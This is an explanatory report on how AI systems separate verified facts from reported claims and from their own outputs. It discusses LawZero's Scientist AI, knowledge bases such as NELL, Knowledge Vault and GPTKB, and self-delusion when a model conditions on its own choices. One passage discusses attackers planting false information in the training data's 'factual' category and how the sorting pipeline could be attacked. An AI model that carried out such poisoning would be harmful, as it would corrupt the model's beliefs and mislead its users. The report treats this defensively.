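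The definition also adds variables for which statement appears as each record, so that the model can account for how people collected the data. Without something like these variables, a dataset of reports about collapsed bridges could lead the model to predict that most bridges collapse.

### From "A wrote X" to the probability of X

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the two kinds of record with the Flat Earth Society, whose FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². The dataset would record that the society stated this. The claim itself would remain a hypothesis, which Bengio and colleagues expect to get a negligible probability because it doesn't fit most of the data.

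In their non-technical overview *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". They argue that an ordinary language model trained on it would learn to repeat the claim, and that each further copy would make this worse. With contextualized data, each copy would instead teach the model more about the people who write such things.

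This is plausible, but the source labels don't guarantee it. Suppose each flat-Earth page were only 1.1 times as probable on a flat Earth as on a round one. If the Predictor treated a thousand such pages as independent, it would multiply the odds of a flat Earth by about 10⁴¹. To avoid this, it has to use the labels to learn that the pages have a common cause, such as a community whose members repeat one another.

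The design encourages this kind of inference by requiring the Predictor to explain its records. A companion program, the Explainer, proposes latent variables, which are unobserved statements that might explain a record. Under Requirement 4.6, if the record is "A wrote X", one of these statements must be "X is true". Others might describe A's motives or beliefs. The Predictor then gives each statement a probability, and training adjusts these probabilities according to how well the statements explain the data.

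The newsletter is the simplest example of this. The probability that it reports the closure is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8, or 0.23. The case where the bridge really closed contributes 0.19 of that, and 0.19 / 0.23 is the 0.826 from before. So a Predictor that explains the report in this way has to assign a probability to the closure.

In a large dataset, the claim "the bridge closed in 1962" would also have to fit with repair invoices, traffic counts and bus timetables. Bengio and colleagues think statements about the world will therefore tend to be central to the best explanations. One fact can explain what many people said, while "A said so" explains only what A said. They also expect the Predictor to use the names and dates in the records to weight sources by reliability.

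After training, a user can ask two different questions. She can ask whether the bridge closed in 1962, or whether a newsletter would say that it did. Bengio says that the second kind of question gets the answer an ordinary language model would give, which is what a person would write. (The design treats the Predictor's own published answers as interventions, so they don't count as evidence for what they assert.)

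### Targets of exactly 0 and 1

The posterior gives a probability of exactly 1 to every record and exactly 0 to everything that contradicts the records. The outputs of programs, proven theorems and their logical consequences can also have these probabilities. But Definition 3.19 keeps every output of the trained Predictor strictly between 0 and 1.

Bengio and colleagues describe this as a convention for training. The training program works with log-odds, which become infinite at probabilities of 0 and 1. Probabilities strictly between those values keep the error finite, as well as the gradients, which determine how to adjust the Predictor's weights. The Predictor can approach 1 as closely as its number format allows. With 16 binary digits after the point, for example, the highest value below 1 is 1 − 1/65,536, or about 0.99998.

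This resembles Cromwell's rule, but its purpose isn't to allow for error. In the Scientist AI, the missing 1/65,536 would come from the number format and would be unrelated to how often thermometers fail. The target itself doesn't allow for a mistake in a record.

Near probabilities of 0 and 1, the main danger is that the Predictor's probability is far more extreme than the posterior. Bengio and colleagues define this failure with a threshold ρ. If ρ is 0.1, the Predictor fails on a query when it gives a probability above 0.95 while the posterior is below 0.9, or below 0.05 while the posterior is above 0.1. They prove that the share of such queries shrinks towards zero as training continues.

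The proof is short because the result follows almost immediately from the assumption that the Predictor's answers converge on the posterior for nearly all the queries users will ask. It also compares the Predictor with the posterior, not with the world, so if the records are misleading, a Predictor can match the posterior and still be confidently wrong. Bengio said in his talk that people could trust the system when it was highly confident that something was true, but he added that this holds as data and computing power grow. The proof gives no error rate for a system of any given size.

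### Sorting facts from reports

Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization has to achieve but don't provide an algorithm for it. The gap is serious because they assume in their mathematics that only true statements enter the dataset. A false claim can be recorded truthfully as a communication act, since somebody did make the claim. But if the sorting program files it as a factual observation, the claim gets a probability of one, and further evidence can't lower it.

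They acknowledge that rare errors are possible, and they recommend quality checks to flag suspicious records and more caution in safety-critical uses. The checks would help more than general caution, because the Predictor is learning to imitate a posterior in which the misfiled record is certain. Two factual records could also contradict each other. If the prior rules out both being true, the dataset has probability zero and the posterior is undefined. Someone would then have to remove one of the records and retrain the Predictor.

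The plans for an early version make the sorting look even harder. On the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, host Rob Wiblin suggested that existing language models could label who said what and, with some human oversight, produce a set of trusted facts, limited at first to things that 99.9% of people would agree with. Bengio replied, "that's exactly the plan", and said that the mathematics probably wouldn't apply to such a rough system. Wide agreement is a different standard from measurement, computation or proof. Facts written by a language model would also be generated claims, which training would then treat as certain.

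Measurements are less direct than the definition suggests. One of LawZero's examples of a factual statement is that the average temperature in Zagreb in 2024 was 55.9°F. To produce that average, somebody chose the weather stations, collected their readings and did the calculation. Each reading is also a kind of report that can be wrong. For example, a thermometer in direct sunlight shows too high a temperature. Instruments have hit rates and false-alarm rates, just as newsletters do. If one factual record in a thousand is wrong, a dataset with a million of them contains a thousand falsehoods that have probability 1 under the posterior.

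The definition could work here if the developers applied it strictly, recording that a particular thermometer displayed 13.3°C at noon and leaving the air temperature as an unobserved variable. But Requirement 4.6 adds a truth variable only when somebody has communicated a claim. The design would need a similar rule for instruments, so that "the thermometer displayed 13.3°C" had to be explained partly by the air temperature and partly by whether the thermometer worked.

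The paper's example of a verified fact, "The Earth orbits the Sun", is hard to fit into the definition. No instrument displays that sentence, no program outputs it, and it isn't a theorem. Astronomers inferred it from many observations. LawZero's example, "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer", has the same problem. Elsewhere in their paper, Bengio and colleagues say that scientific theories count as communication acts, so that the Predictor can weigh them against rivals without accepting the current consensus. They also say that the designers of the sorting step may give some scientific statements a factual meaning. The statement about the Earth's orbit could then count as a verified fact, but the designers' judgment would become another source of certainty.

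A rule that admits "the Earth orbits the Sun" as a certain fact could also admit false claims, even though being too sure of this one would harm nobody. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that Ptolemy did write that "the Sun revolves around the Earth", although the claim itself is false. Astronomers in 1400 would very likely have included it in a list of verified facts. A safer rule would record the planetary observations as facts and let the Predictor work out the orbit, which would then have a probability very close to one.

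The factual category would also be a target for anyone who wanted to plant false information. When an audience member at his talk asked about this, Bengio answered that developers would use the factual form only for data they knew to be true, and that they would have to secure the process and confirm that a page came from its stated site. Under those conditions, an attacker who posts a lie on a website adds only another communication act. Bengio and colleagues say this gives partial protection but doesn't rule out attacks on the sorting program or on the training data as a whole.

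### Does "X is true" keep its meaning?

In history, psychology and politics, almost all the records would be communication acts. They might contain thousands of sentences about why a government fell and no factual observation on the subject. The Predictor could then learn to use the factual form properly for chemistry, where it has measurements, but badly for history.

Bengio and colleagues answer that Requirement 4.6 trains the Predictor on the factual form in every field, because the Predictor has to assign a probability to "X is true" whenever somebody asserts X. They also expect that the Predictor should be able to infer what a historical claim means, because the words in it appear in many other sentences, some of them about measured facts. They describe these as assumptions that developers need to test.

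Requirement 4.6 ensures that the variable exists and has a probability, but not that it represents what its wording means. In a field with no verified facts, "X is true" might come to represent something like "well-informed people would say X". That variable would also explain many reports at once, and it would usually give similar answers, except where well-informed people are wrong. Those are the cases where a system that distinguishes truth from consensus would be most useful.

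When another audience member asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio named this problem. He said he had arguments that the meaning of the latent variables shouldn't drift, but couldn't completely rule out that it would. He suggested tests to check that the variables' meanings match an ordinary language model's interpretation of them.

Bengio and colleagues propose several tests of the Predictor. Developers could compare its answers to pairs of queries that differ only in form, such as "the bridge closed in 1962" and "the newsletter said that the bridge closed in 1962". They could check that it gives paraphrases and translations the same probability, and that it doesn't give contradictory statements high probabilities at the same time. They could also use the factual form to query it about kinds of statement that appeared mostly as communication acts during training.

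These tests would catch a Predictor that had confused the two forms. They might miss one that had learned to report expert consensus, because consensus answers can also be consistent with each other and stay the same when a question is paraphrased. A more demanding test would use questions that most published sources got wrong until a decisive measurement. Developers would leave that measurement and everything written after it out of the records, then ask for the answer in factual form. The test would be fair only if the remaining records contained enough other evidence to favour the correct answer.

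The paper supports its design with argument and proof but reports no experiments. Fornasiere and colleagues say work is under way to test each component at increasing scales. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin noted that not everyone is convinced by the idea, and Bengio described two kinds of experiment that LawZero wanted to run. One would train small models, with fewer than about 10 billion weights, from scratch. The other would further train an existing language model on contextualized data.

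The second kind of experiment, which trains an existing model further, costs less, but the mathematical guarantees don't cover it. They require training from scratch, and an existing model has already learned from text that mixes facts with claims. Bengio hopes to show that such a model becomes more honest as the further training continues, without becoming less capable. Experiments that add source labels to the training text of ordinary language models can test part of the idea, but those models lack the Scientist AI's truth variables and training target.

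## How do explicit knowledge bases keep facts, assumptions and guesses apart?

A knowledge base is a store of separate statements that programs can look up and reason with. Each statement has its own entry, so a builder can attach a label, a probability or a source to it. This is much harder with a claim spread over a language model's weights. Builders have tried all three methods, and each captures information that the others leave out.

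### Truth maintenance

Programs that solve problems often have to make assumptions to proceed, then drop those that turn out to be wrong. The hard part is finding every conclusion that relied on a dropped assumption. Doyle (1978), in *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance*, describes a component that does this by storing each statement with the reasons for it.

Doyle calls a stored reason a justification. For a justification to hold, every statement on its first list must be "in" (believed) and every statement on its second list must be "out" (not believed). A statement is in if at least one of its justifications holds, and out otherwise. A premise has a justification with both lists empty, so it always holds. An ordinary deduction depends only on statements that are in. An assumption depends on at least one statement being out, so the system believes it for lack of a reason to think otherwise.

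Here are four statements about the first bridge:

| No. | Statement | Type | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The register lists 1931 | Premise | Always holds |
| 2 | The register's entry is accurate | Assumption | "The entry is an estimate" is out |
| 3 | The bridge opened in 1931 | Derived | 1 and 2 are in |
| 4 | The bridge turned fifty in 1981 | Derived | 3 is in |

Suppose someone finds a note in the register's files showing that the year was an engineer's estimate. "The entry is an estimate" comes in, so statement 2 loses its only justification and goes out. Statement 3 then goes out, followed by statement 4. Statement 1 stays in because the register still lists 1931. If the system had also derived the opening year from a dated photograph, statement 3 would have had a second justification, and statements 3 and 4 would have stayed in.

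Doyle points out that "out" doesn't mean false. After the retraction, the system treats the claim that the bridge opened in 1931 as neither true nor false. This is better justified than marking the claim false, but it discards the engineer's estimate, which is still some evidence for the year. A system with credences would have lowered its credence from 0.98 instead.

The most useful rule for a system that writes its own claims is the ban on circular support. Statements 3 and 4 imply each other, so a program might also record statement 4 as a justification for statement 3. Once statement 2 goes out, statements 3 and 4 still support each other. Doyle's system requires a non-circular chain of justifications for every belief, so it drops both. But the rule works only on recorded justifications. If a program saves "The bridge turned fifty in 1981" to a file and later loads the file as a list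 of premises, the system can't detect the circle.

Doyle's program in effect gives premises a credence of one, which is another weakness when beliefs conflict. Suppose a newspaper from 1933 describes passengers crossing by ferry because there was no bridge. The program traces both sides of the contradiction back to the assumptions behind them (that the register is accurate, and that the newspaper is), records that they can't all hold, and retracts one. Its records don't include which assumption is more probable. It considers only assumptions for retraction because it presumes that premises and ordinary deductions are correct. If a builder had entered "The bridge opened in 1931" as a premise, the program would have had to retract the assumption that the newspaper is accurate. If the newspaper's claim were also a premise, the program would have found nothing to retract, and the contradiction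 would have remained.

Johan de Kleer, who had used such systems to find faults in electronic circuits, disliked having to keep the whole database consistent at every moment, because a program then couldn't compare two incompatible explanations side by side. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes an alternative in which each statement has a label listing the smallest sets of assumptions from which it follows. If A is the assumption that the register is accurate and B the assumption that the photograph's date is right, the label of "The bridge opened in 1931" is {A}, {B}. When A proves untenable, the program deletes the sets that contain A and leaves {B}. It can also keep drawing conclusions from the register and the newspaper separately, as long as it doesn't combine the two.

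This makes switching between sets of assumptions quick, but n assumptions have up to 2ⁿ combinations, more than a million for twenty. De Kleer's program avoids listing them all, though labels can still become very long. He recommends the design for tasks that need many of the possible solutions, and says that finding only a few takes extra work. Both designs also need the rest of the software to report every inference it makes, which is a lot of work for whoever maintains it.

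### Certain and uncertain entries in one table

De Kleer's label is a logical formula under which the statement holds if A or B holds. A probabilistic database keeps a similar formula, called the lineage, for every row it derives, and gives each original row a probability. Rows that are certain have probability one and share a table with uncertain rows.

Take two independent rows:

- r₁: a certain contractor built the first bridge (0.9)
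- r₂: this contractor bought all its steel from a certain mill (0.8)

A query for bridges with steel from the mill returns the first bridge, with the lineage "r₁ and r₂" and a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If an archive later proves who built the bridge, the probability of r₁ rises to 1 and that of the derived row rises to 0.8.

Keeping the formula prevents errors in later queries. Suppose somebody asks how probable it is that the contractor built the bridge and that the bridge contains the mill's steel. A program that kept only the numbers would multiply 0.9 by 0.72 and get 0.648, which counts the doubt about the contractor twice. The lineage is "r₁ and (r₁ and r₂)", which simplifies to "r₁ and r₂", so the right answer is still 0.72.

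This bookkeeping takes a lot of computation. For some queries that join as few as three tables, no known method computes the exact probability quickly once the tables are large, so developers use approximations. The simplest designs also treat any row missing from the table as false. A bridge could contain the mill's steel because a different contractor bought it there, but if no row records that possibility, it gets a probability of zero. This breaks Cromwell's rule that nothing possible should get a probability of zero, and it happens because data is missing, without anyone having judged the claim impossible.

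Markov logic, which Matthew Richardson and Pedro Domingos introduced in 2006, extends the idea from rows to rules. Each rule has a weight, and the probability of a complete description of the world, called a possible world, is:

P(world) = exp(w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …) / Z

Here n₁ is the number of cases in which the first rule holds in that world, w₁ is the rule's weight, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Someone building a knowledge base might give the rule "bridges with the same steelwork opened within five years of each other" a weight of 2. Each exception then makes a world about 7.4 (e²) times less probable, other things being equal. The rule "a bridge has only one opening year" can have an infinite weight, which gives every world that breaks it a probability of zero.

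Infinite weights cause the same problem as infinite log-odds, and if two rules with infinite weights contradict each other, no world is possible. Finite weights still leave some worlds possible when rules conflict, but they are hard to set by hand because the effect of one rule depends on all the others that involve the same facts. For the same reason, a weight of 2 doesn't correspond to any particular probability that the rule is true.

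### Storing the amount of evidence

A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Suppose a system relies on two archives. It has no information about the first, and it has found the second right in 99 of 198 checks. It should assign each archive a 0.5 probability of being right, but the next few results should change its estimate for the first much more than for the second.

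The Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a rate, can represent the difference. Beta(a, b) has a mean of a/(a + b). Each success adds one to a, and each failure adds one to b. The unknown archive starts at Beta(1, 1), which makes every accuracy rate equally likely, while the checked one has reached Beta(100, 100). If each archive then gets ten answers right in a row, the unknown one moves to Beta(11, 1), with a mean of 0.92, and the checked one moves to Beta(110, 100), with a mean of 0.52.

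Audun Jøsang's subjective logic represents the evidence for and against a statement as three numbers for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. With its usual settings, the distribution Beta(1, 1) becomes 0, 0 and 1, while Beta(100, 100) becomes 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. *Probabilistic Logic Networks*, by Goertzel, Iklé and colleagues, proposes a similar scheme for general-purpose AI. Each statement gets a probability and a confidence value, also called the weight of evidence. The scheme is meant to handle inferences with billions of premises.

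Goertzel and colleagues argue that standard Bayesian methods have no generally workable way to handle this second layer of uncertainty. That seems too strong, since the Beta distribution is a standard Bayesian tool and handles the two archives well. Their complaint is more convincing when applied to priors, because somebody has to choose a prior distribution for every kind of statement in the store, and they think such choices often lack a good motivation. Their solution combines ranges of probabilities with rules of thumb that they call non-probabilistic.

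The second number has a clear meaning for a rate, such as an archive's accuracy, where the evidence comes in countable cases. It is harder to interpret for a one-off claim, such as the year a bridge opened. It also doesn't record where the evidence came from. A count of 198 represents 198 checks only if they were separate, and a program that counts copies as checks will assign very high confidence to claims with very little evidence.

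### NELL and the cost of promotion

In the designs above, somebody enters the facts. The Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), a program at Carnegie Mellon University, filled its own knowledge base by reading the web. Andrew Carlson and colleagues described it in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (2010). NELL started with categories such as cities and companies, relations between them, and about a dozen examples of each. From the examples it learned text patterns that tend to surround members of a category. It used the patterns to find new candidates, promoted the best ones to beliefs, and used the beliefs as further examples.

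NELL promoted a candidate to a belief if one of its components gave it a probability above 0.9, or if several components proposed it with lower confidence. It rejected candidates that conflicted with an existing belief, such as a claim that something was a city when it was already listed in a category that excludes cities. The 2010 version never demoted a belief.

After 67 days NELL had promoted about 242,000 beliefs, and the researchers estimated that 74% were correct. In samples from three successive periods of the run, precision (the share of new beliefs that were correct) fell from 90% to 71% and then to 57%. Tom Mitchell, who led the project, described one cause to the *New York Times*. NELL had classified internet cookies as baked goods. Because people delete internet cookies, it then classified other things that people delete, such as files, as baked goods too.

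Carlson and colleagues wanted NELL's components to make uncorrelated errors, so that agreement between them would count as independent evidence. But the components all learned from the same set of promoted beliefs. Once internet cookies had been promoted by mistake, a component that read text patterns and one that read web tables could both learn the error, and their agreement would then be weak evidence. Promotion turned a candidate into a training example, and NELL had no routine way to reverse it. People later had to correct some of its categories.

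### Google's Knowledge Vault

Google's Knowledge Vault stored a probability with every candidate fact and left users of the data to decide which ones to accept. Xin Luna Dong and colleagues described it in *Knowledge Vault* (2014). Its programs extracted triples (statements made up of a subject, a relation and an object) from text, tables and other parts of web pages. Another program estimated each triple's probability from the number of sources it came from and the extractors' confidence scores. It used the square root of the number of sources so that facts repeated on thousands of pages wouldn't dominate.

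The result was 1.6 billion triples, of which 324 million had a probability of at least 0.7 and 271 million had at least 0.9. Unlike NELL's fixed rule, these scores let users choose their own threshold, and because Dong and colleagues calibrated them, users can estimate how many false triples a lower threshold would add. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.7 adds 53 million triples, of which 10% to 30% should be false, or roughly 5 to 16 million.

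The calibration has limits. Dong and colleagues tested it against Freebase, a database built partly by volunteers. If Freebase listed a birthplace for a person, they counted any other birthplace as false, and if it listed none, they left the triple out of the test. The scores are therefore best tested for subjects that Freebase already covered, and about a third of the triples scored above 0.9 were not in Freebase.

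The Vault's probabilities also combined evidence extracted from web pages with prior estimates of which triples were likely. These estimates came from patterns in Freebase, for instance that two people with a child in common are often married. Adding the estimates raised the number of triples above 0.9 from about 100 million to 271 million. A score of 0.9 could therefore come from many web pages or from a single weak extraction of something that Freebase made plausible, and a user who saw only the score couldn't tell which. The extractors had also learned from examples in Freebase, so an error there could affect both kinds of support.

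### A knowledge base out of a language model

GPTKB takes its triples from a language model instead of from web pages. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini for facts about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then for facts about every person, place or organisation named in the answer, and so on through ten rounds. This produced 101 million triples in 27 hours. In this report's terms, every triple is a generated claim, and Hu and colleagues say "belief base" would be as good a name as "knowledge base".

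They have since changed both the model and the method.

| Version | Model | Triples | Cost of model calls | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (2024) | GPT-4o-mini | 101 million | $3,500 | 31% | 7% |
| 1.5 (2025) | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | $14,136 | 75% | 14% |
| 2.0 (2026) | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | 38.4 million | $6,992 | 94.5% | 2% |

The accuracy figures come from different tests. For the first version, another language model compared 1,000 triples with short excerpts from web searches. The excerpts confirmed 31% of the triples, and a further 61% were merely plausible. People checked 100 triples for version 1.5 (*GPTKB v1.5*, 2025) and 200 for version 2.0. Some of the apparent progress may therefore reflect more thorough checking. Because the version 2.0 sample is small, that version's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 90% to 97%.

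Even so, the table shows that higher accuracy can mean lower coverage. Taken at face value, its figures imply that version 1.5 holds about 75 million true triples and 14 million false ones, while version 2.0 holds about 36 million true ones and fewer than a million false ones. Which version is better depends on whether a user can check an answer before relying on it.

The first version also shows that a model's separate answers are often inconsistent. Of 318,000 triples stating that one person is married to another, only 8,000 had a counterpart in the other direction. The store contained several entries for the river Elbe, some with a length of 1,094 km and others with 1,091 km. When Hu and colleagues asked about Vannevar Bush 100 times, 52 of the runs returned around 21 triples each. Those 52 runs produced 79 different triples, and the average triple appeared in only 14 of them. A single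 run therefore gives little indication of how consistently the model would produce any particular claim.

Version 2.0 does much more to keep its entries apart. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes how the program decides whether each name refers to something already in the store. "Munich" might be the city or the 2005 film, so the program shows a model the triple in which the name appeared, along with descriptions of the closest existing entries. The model can choose an entry, answer that none fits, or answer that it is unsure. In a manual check of 100 cases where the program had matched a name to an existing entry with a different name, 91 matches were right, and each wrong match can attach true facts to the wrong entry.

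*GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) presents a website where users can inspect these decisions. For each fact, it shows the chain of questions that led to it from Vannevar Bush, the names involved and the candidates the model considered. The paper states that for such a knowledge base this provenance "is itself evidence of trustworthiness". It does help a reader find a wrong match, but the chain comes entirely from the model and doesn't lead back to any document. If the store contained the claim that the second bridge opened in 1934, the record would show which prompt produced it but not whether the model had learned the year or made it up.

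Price comparisons need the same caution. Hu and colleagues put the cost of model calls for the first version at $0.0001 per correct triple, against earlier estimates of $2 to $6 for knowledge bases built by hand and $0.01 to $0.15 for automated ones. Their figure excludes the cost of checking which triples are correct. At ten cents each, checking all 101 million would cost about $10 million.

### References and ranks for single claims

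Wikidata, the database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, holds 1.62 billion statements, according to Hu and colleagues. Each statement can have its own references and has one of three ranks: preferred, normal or deprecated. If the register gives 1931 for the first bridge and a popular guidebook gives 1934, an editor who has established that the guidebook is wrong can keep both statements, each with its reference, and mark 1934 as deprecated. Ordinary queries then skip 1934. Keeping the deprecated statement instead of deleting it also makes other editors less likely to add the date again, because they can see that it has already been rejected.

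A statement's rank doesn't measure how likely it is to be true, though. Editors often mark a city's latest population figure as preferred, but the older figures, left at normal rank, are just as true for their own years. Many statements have no references. Some cite only the edition of Wikipedia from which a program copied them, so Wikipedia can't independently confirm them.

A nanopublication packages one scientific claim with its provenance and the details of who published it. The standard format is designed for claims with a single source, so it is awkward for claims that a program assembled from many papers. *Provenance-Driven Nanopublications* (Menotti, Marchesin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a database of more than 230,000 machine-made claims about genes and cancer. One of these claims is that a certain gene suppresses pancreatic tumours. Its record in the standard format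 shows that a program asserted the claim after collecting scientific literature "from different sources", but doesn't list those sources.

Menotti and colleagues add a section that lists each piece of evidence, including any that conflicts with the claim. If ten papers support a link between a gene and a cancer and two refute it, the record can list all twelve. They published 197,511 claims in this form. A reader who doubts a claim can check the papers, and if a journal retracts a paper, a program can find every claim that relied on it. Doyle's justifications worked in a similar way, but here the program must then weigh the remaining papers, because losing one of ten rarely determines whether the claim is true.

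Menotti and colleagues also had three language models rate 45,649 of the claims, and recorded the ratings as relations of trust between each model and each claim. They describe the models as external agents that had no part in creating the claims. The models weren't involved in the extraction, but they may well have been trained on the same papers, so their approval isn't an independent source. The ratings are stored separately, so a user can at least leave them out when counting the evidence.

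## Why is a model's own output not new evidence?

A language model that rates claims from papers it was trained on is not fully independent of those papers, because the two sources partly overlap. When a system rereads a statement it wrote itself, the overlap is complete, so the statement adds no new evidence.

### The independence argument

Suppose the system has worked out from old traffic counts that the first bridge closed for repairs in 1962, and gives this a credence of 0.7. It writes "The bridge closed in 1962" to a file. Later it opens the file, treats the sentence as an independent report, and applies the newsletter's likelihood ratio of 19. It then does this a second time.

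| Stage | Odds | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading the file | 7 to 3 | 0.7 |
| After the first reading | 133 to 3 | 0.978 |
| After the second reading | 2,527 to 3 | 0.999 |
| Correct value throughout | 7 to 3 | 0.7 |

To see why the last row is right, let D be everything the system used, Y its output, and W the claim that the bridge closed. The system computes Y from D and some random numbers.

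1. Once D is fixed, only the random numbers can change Y.
2. The random numbers have no connection with the bridge, so P(Y | D, W) = P(Y | D, not-W).
3. The likelihood ratio of Y is therefore 1, and P(W | D, Y) = P(W | D).

For a language model, D includes the weights as well as the context. A person who has seen neither the weights nor the traffic counts can learn from the model's answer, because it draws on information she doesn't have, and the model's track record helps her judge how far to trust it. But a record of being right 95% of the time gives the model no reason to raise its credence in a claim it holds at 0.7. If its credences are calibrated, such claims turn out true 70% of the time, however accurate its other claims are.

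If the program deletes the traffic counts and keeps only the sentence, the sentence is the only remaining trace of D. Reading it should then bring the credence back to 0.7 but no higher, and the program can restore the 0.7 only if it also stored that number.

### Guesses that look like an expert's choices

People who write that a bridge opened in 1934 have usually looked it up. A model trained on their sentences can learn, correctly, that such a sentence is good evidence of the opening year. When the model writes the sentence as a guess, the same learned connection makes the guess look like good evidence too.

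Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) describe the causal form of this mistake in *Shaking the foundations* and call it self-delusion. In their smallest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the box that holds it. A model learns from recordings of the expert's choices but never sees what the expert knew, and it can predict that whichever box the expert picks will hold the prize. If the model picks a box at random and conditions on its own pick as if the expert had made it, it becomes certain that it has found the prize.

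The expert doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose experts pick the right box 90% of the time. The model starts at 0.5 for each box and happens to pick box 1. If it treats the pick as an expert's, the odds on box 1 become 9 to 1, a credence of 0.9. Before anyone opens the box, the model picks box 1 again. If it counts this as the pick of a second, independent expert, the odds become 81 to 1, a credence of 0.988. But the second pick was likely to match the first, because the model drew it from its own prediction of what the next expert would choose. At a credence of 0.9, that prediction gives box 1 a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82.

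The remedy is to treat the pick as an intervention, a value that the system set by its own action. The notation is do(a), for a pick a. An expert's pick depends on where the prize is, but the model's pick doesn't, so the calculation has to cut that link. If θ is the box with the prize and o is what somebody finds on opening the chosen box, the two updates are (with ∝ meaning "proportional to"):

Conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

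Intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The only difference is the factor P(a | θ), the probability that an expert would have made this pick. Without it, the model can learn from the effects of its actions but not from having chosen them, so its credence stays at 0.5 until somebody opens a box, no matter how many picks it makes.

Ortega and colleagues also ran a longer example with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. If a model treats its own choices as evidence, choosing a machine multiplies the odds that it is the best, relative to any one other machine, by 6. Losing on that machine should divide those odds by 3, but the two updates together double them, so the model becomes more confident in a machine each time it plays it and loses.

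In one simulated run, a model that conditioned on its own choices played the same wrong machine in 19 of 20 rounds, although that machine paid out only five times. Two of the three runs that did this settled on a wrong machine, while all three runs that treated choices as interventions ended up playing mostly the best one. Three runs of each kind only illustrate the difference, but the arithmetic explains it.

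The fault disappears if the model can see what the expert saw. Once the prize's location is visible, the pick gives no further information about it, so conditioning on the pick gives the same answer as intervening on it. Ortega and colleagues expect the fault to be small wherever the observations reveal most of the hidden information. A model summarising a register page in its context is much closer to this case than one guessing a year with no page to read.

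The correction also depends on knowing what causes what. If a host put the prize into whichever box the player chose, the choice would determine where the prize is, and cutting the link between the two would be a mistake.

### Training a model to tell the difference

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method called counterfactual teaching. At each step, the model predicts the expert's next action, samples its own action from that prediction, and adds it to the history. The expert then reveals what she would have done at that point. The training program scores the model on the probability it gave to the expert's action, and passes no correction back through the model's own action. Over many games, the model learns that its own earlier actions are not evidence about the hidden facts.

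This requires an expert who knows the hidden facts and is present throughout, so recordings aren't enough. If the model opens box 2 where the recorded expert opened box 1, the rest of the recording no longer fits the game. Switching to another recording doesn't help, because the prize may have been in a different box in that game. Language models learn mostly from recordings, and Ortega and colleagues describe learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

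Their paper also recommends treating a symbol and its intervened version as two different symbols, which attaches the provenance record to each symbol. Three yes-or-no symbols have 8 possible histories, but 64 if the model must also distinguish which ones it produced. In conversation, either party might have written any word, so a model would have to learn every word in both roles.

In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found a way to do without the expert. They trained a small model on games in which experts open a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five changed from game to game. The experts knew the whole code, so every switch was right once they had finished with it. The model therefore predicted that the lock would open after its own guesses too.

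Douglas and colleagues then retrained the model on its own games, labelling as failures those in which the lock stayed shut. The model opened the lock barely more often than before, 17.1% of the time against 16.3%, but it became much better at predicting whether it had succeeded. Their measure of the gap between predicted and actual success (zero for a perfect match) fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The improvement came from the labels, which recorded whether the lock opened, information the model's output couldn't have supplied by itself.

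They also describe a related failure in which a model's first move becomes misleading evidence about its own skill. In a three-round card game, a player who chooses three diamonds always wins, a player who starts with a heart wins half the time, and everyone else loses. If the training games come from people playing at random, those who start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, so two thirds of the winners started with a heart. A model told to play like a winner therefore starts with a diamond only one time in three, even though it would then always choose two more diamonds and win. Here too, the results of the games correct the error. Each time the model is retrained on its own winning games, the odds that it starts with a diamond double, so the probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3 and then 4/5.

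Under Requirement 3.28 in the paper by Bengio and colleagues on LawZero's Scientist AI, the Predictor must treat its published answers as interventions, and no training signal may flow back through them. A published answer may change the Predictor's probabilities for later events, but not for earlier ones. For example, publishing a 0.9 probability that a bank will fail might frighten its customers, so the Predictor can raise its forecast of next week's withdrawals, but not its probability that the bank was already insolvent last month.

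*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) identifies this rule with counterfactual teaching. It adds that the distinction between the two kinds of update matters only if a predictor models how its own reports are produced. If the predictor receives hypothetical reports from outside, with no account of what produced them, there is no link between a report and its source to cut, so the two updates are the same.

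The rule covers a single training run. Bengio and colleagues allow the consequences of published answers into the dataset for a later run as ordinary observations. Suppose the first Predictor gives 1934 as the second bridge's most probable opening year, and ten newspapers print it. The next dataset would accurately record ten communication acts. The new Predictor would have to infer that they all came from its predecessor's answer, which it could do only if the records or their dates revealed the source.

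### The same fault in sensor networks

Engineers met this problem long before language models existed, in networks of stations that pool their detections. Suppose station A's radar signal is 4 times as likely when an aircraft is present as when the sky is empty, and station B's is 3 times as likely. If the odds of an aircraft start out even, the two signals together justify raising them to 12 to 1.

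Station A sends its odds of 4 to 1 to station B, which combines them with its own signal and sends back 12 to 1. If station A treats this as new evidence and multiplies it by the 4 it already has, it gets 48 to 1. It sends that back, station B multiplies it by the 12 it already has, and the odds reach 576 to 1, though neither radar has taken a second measurement. Tracking engineers call this data incest or rumour propagation.

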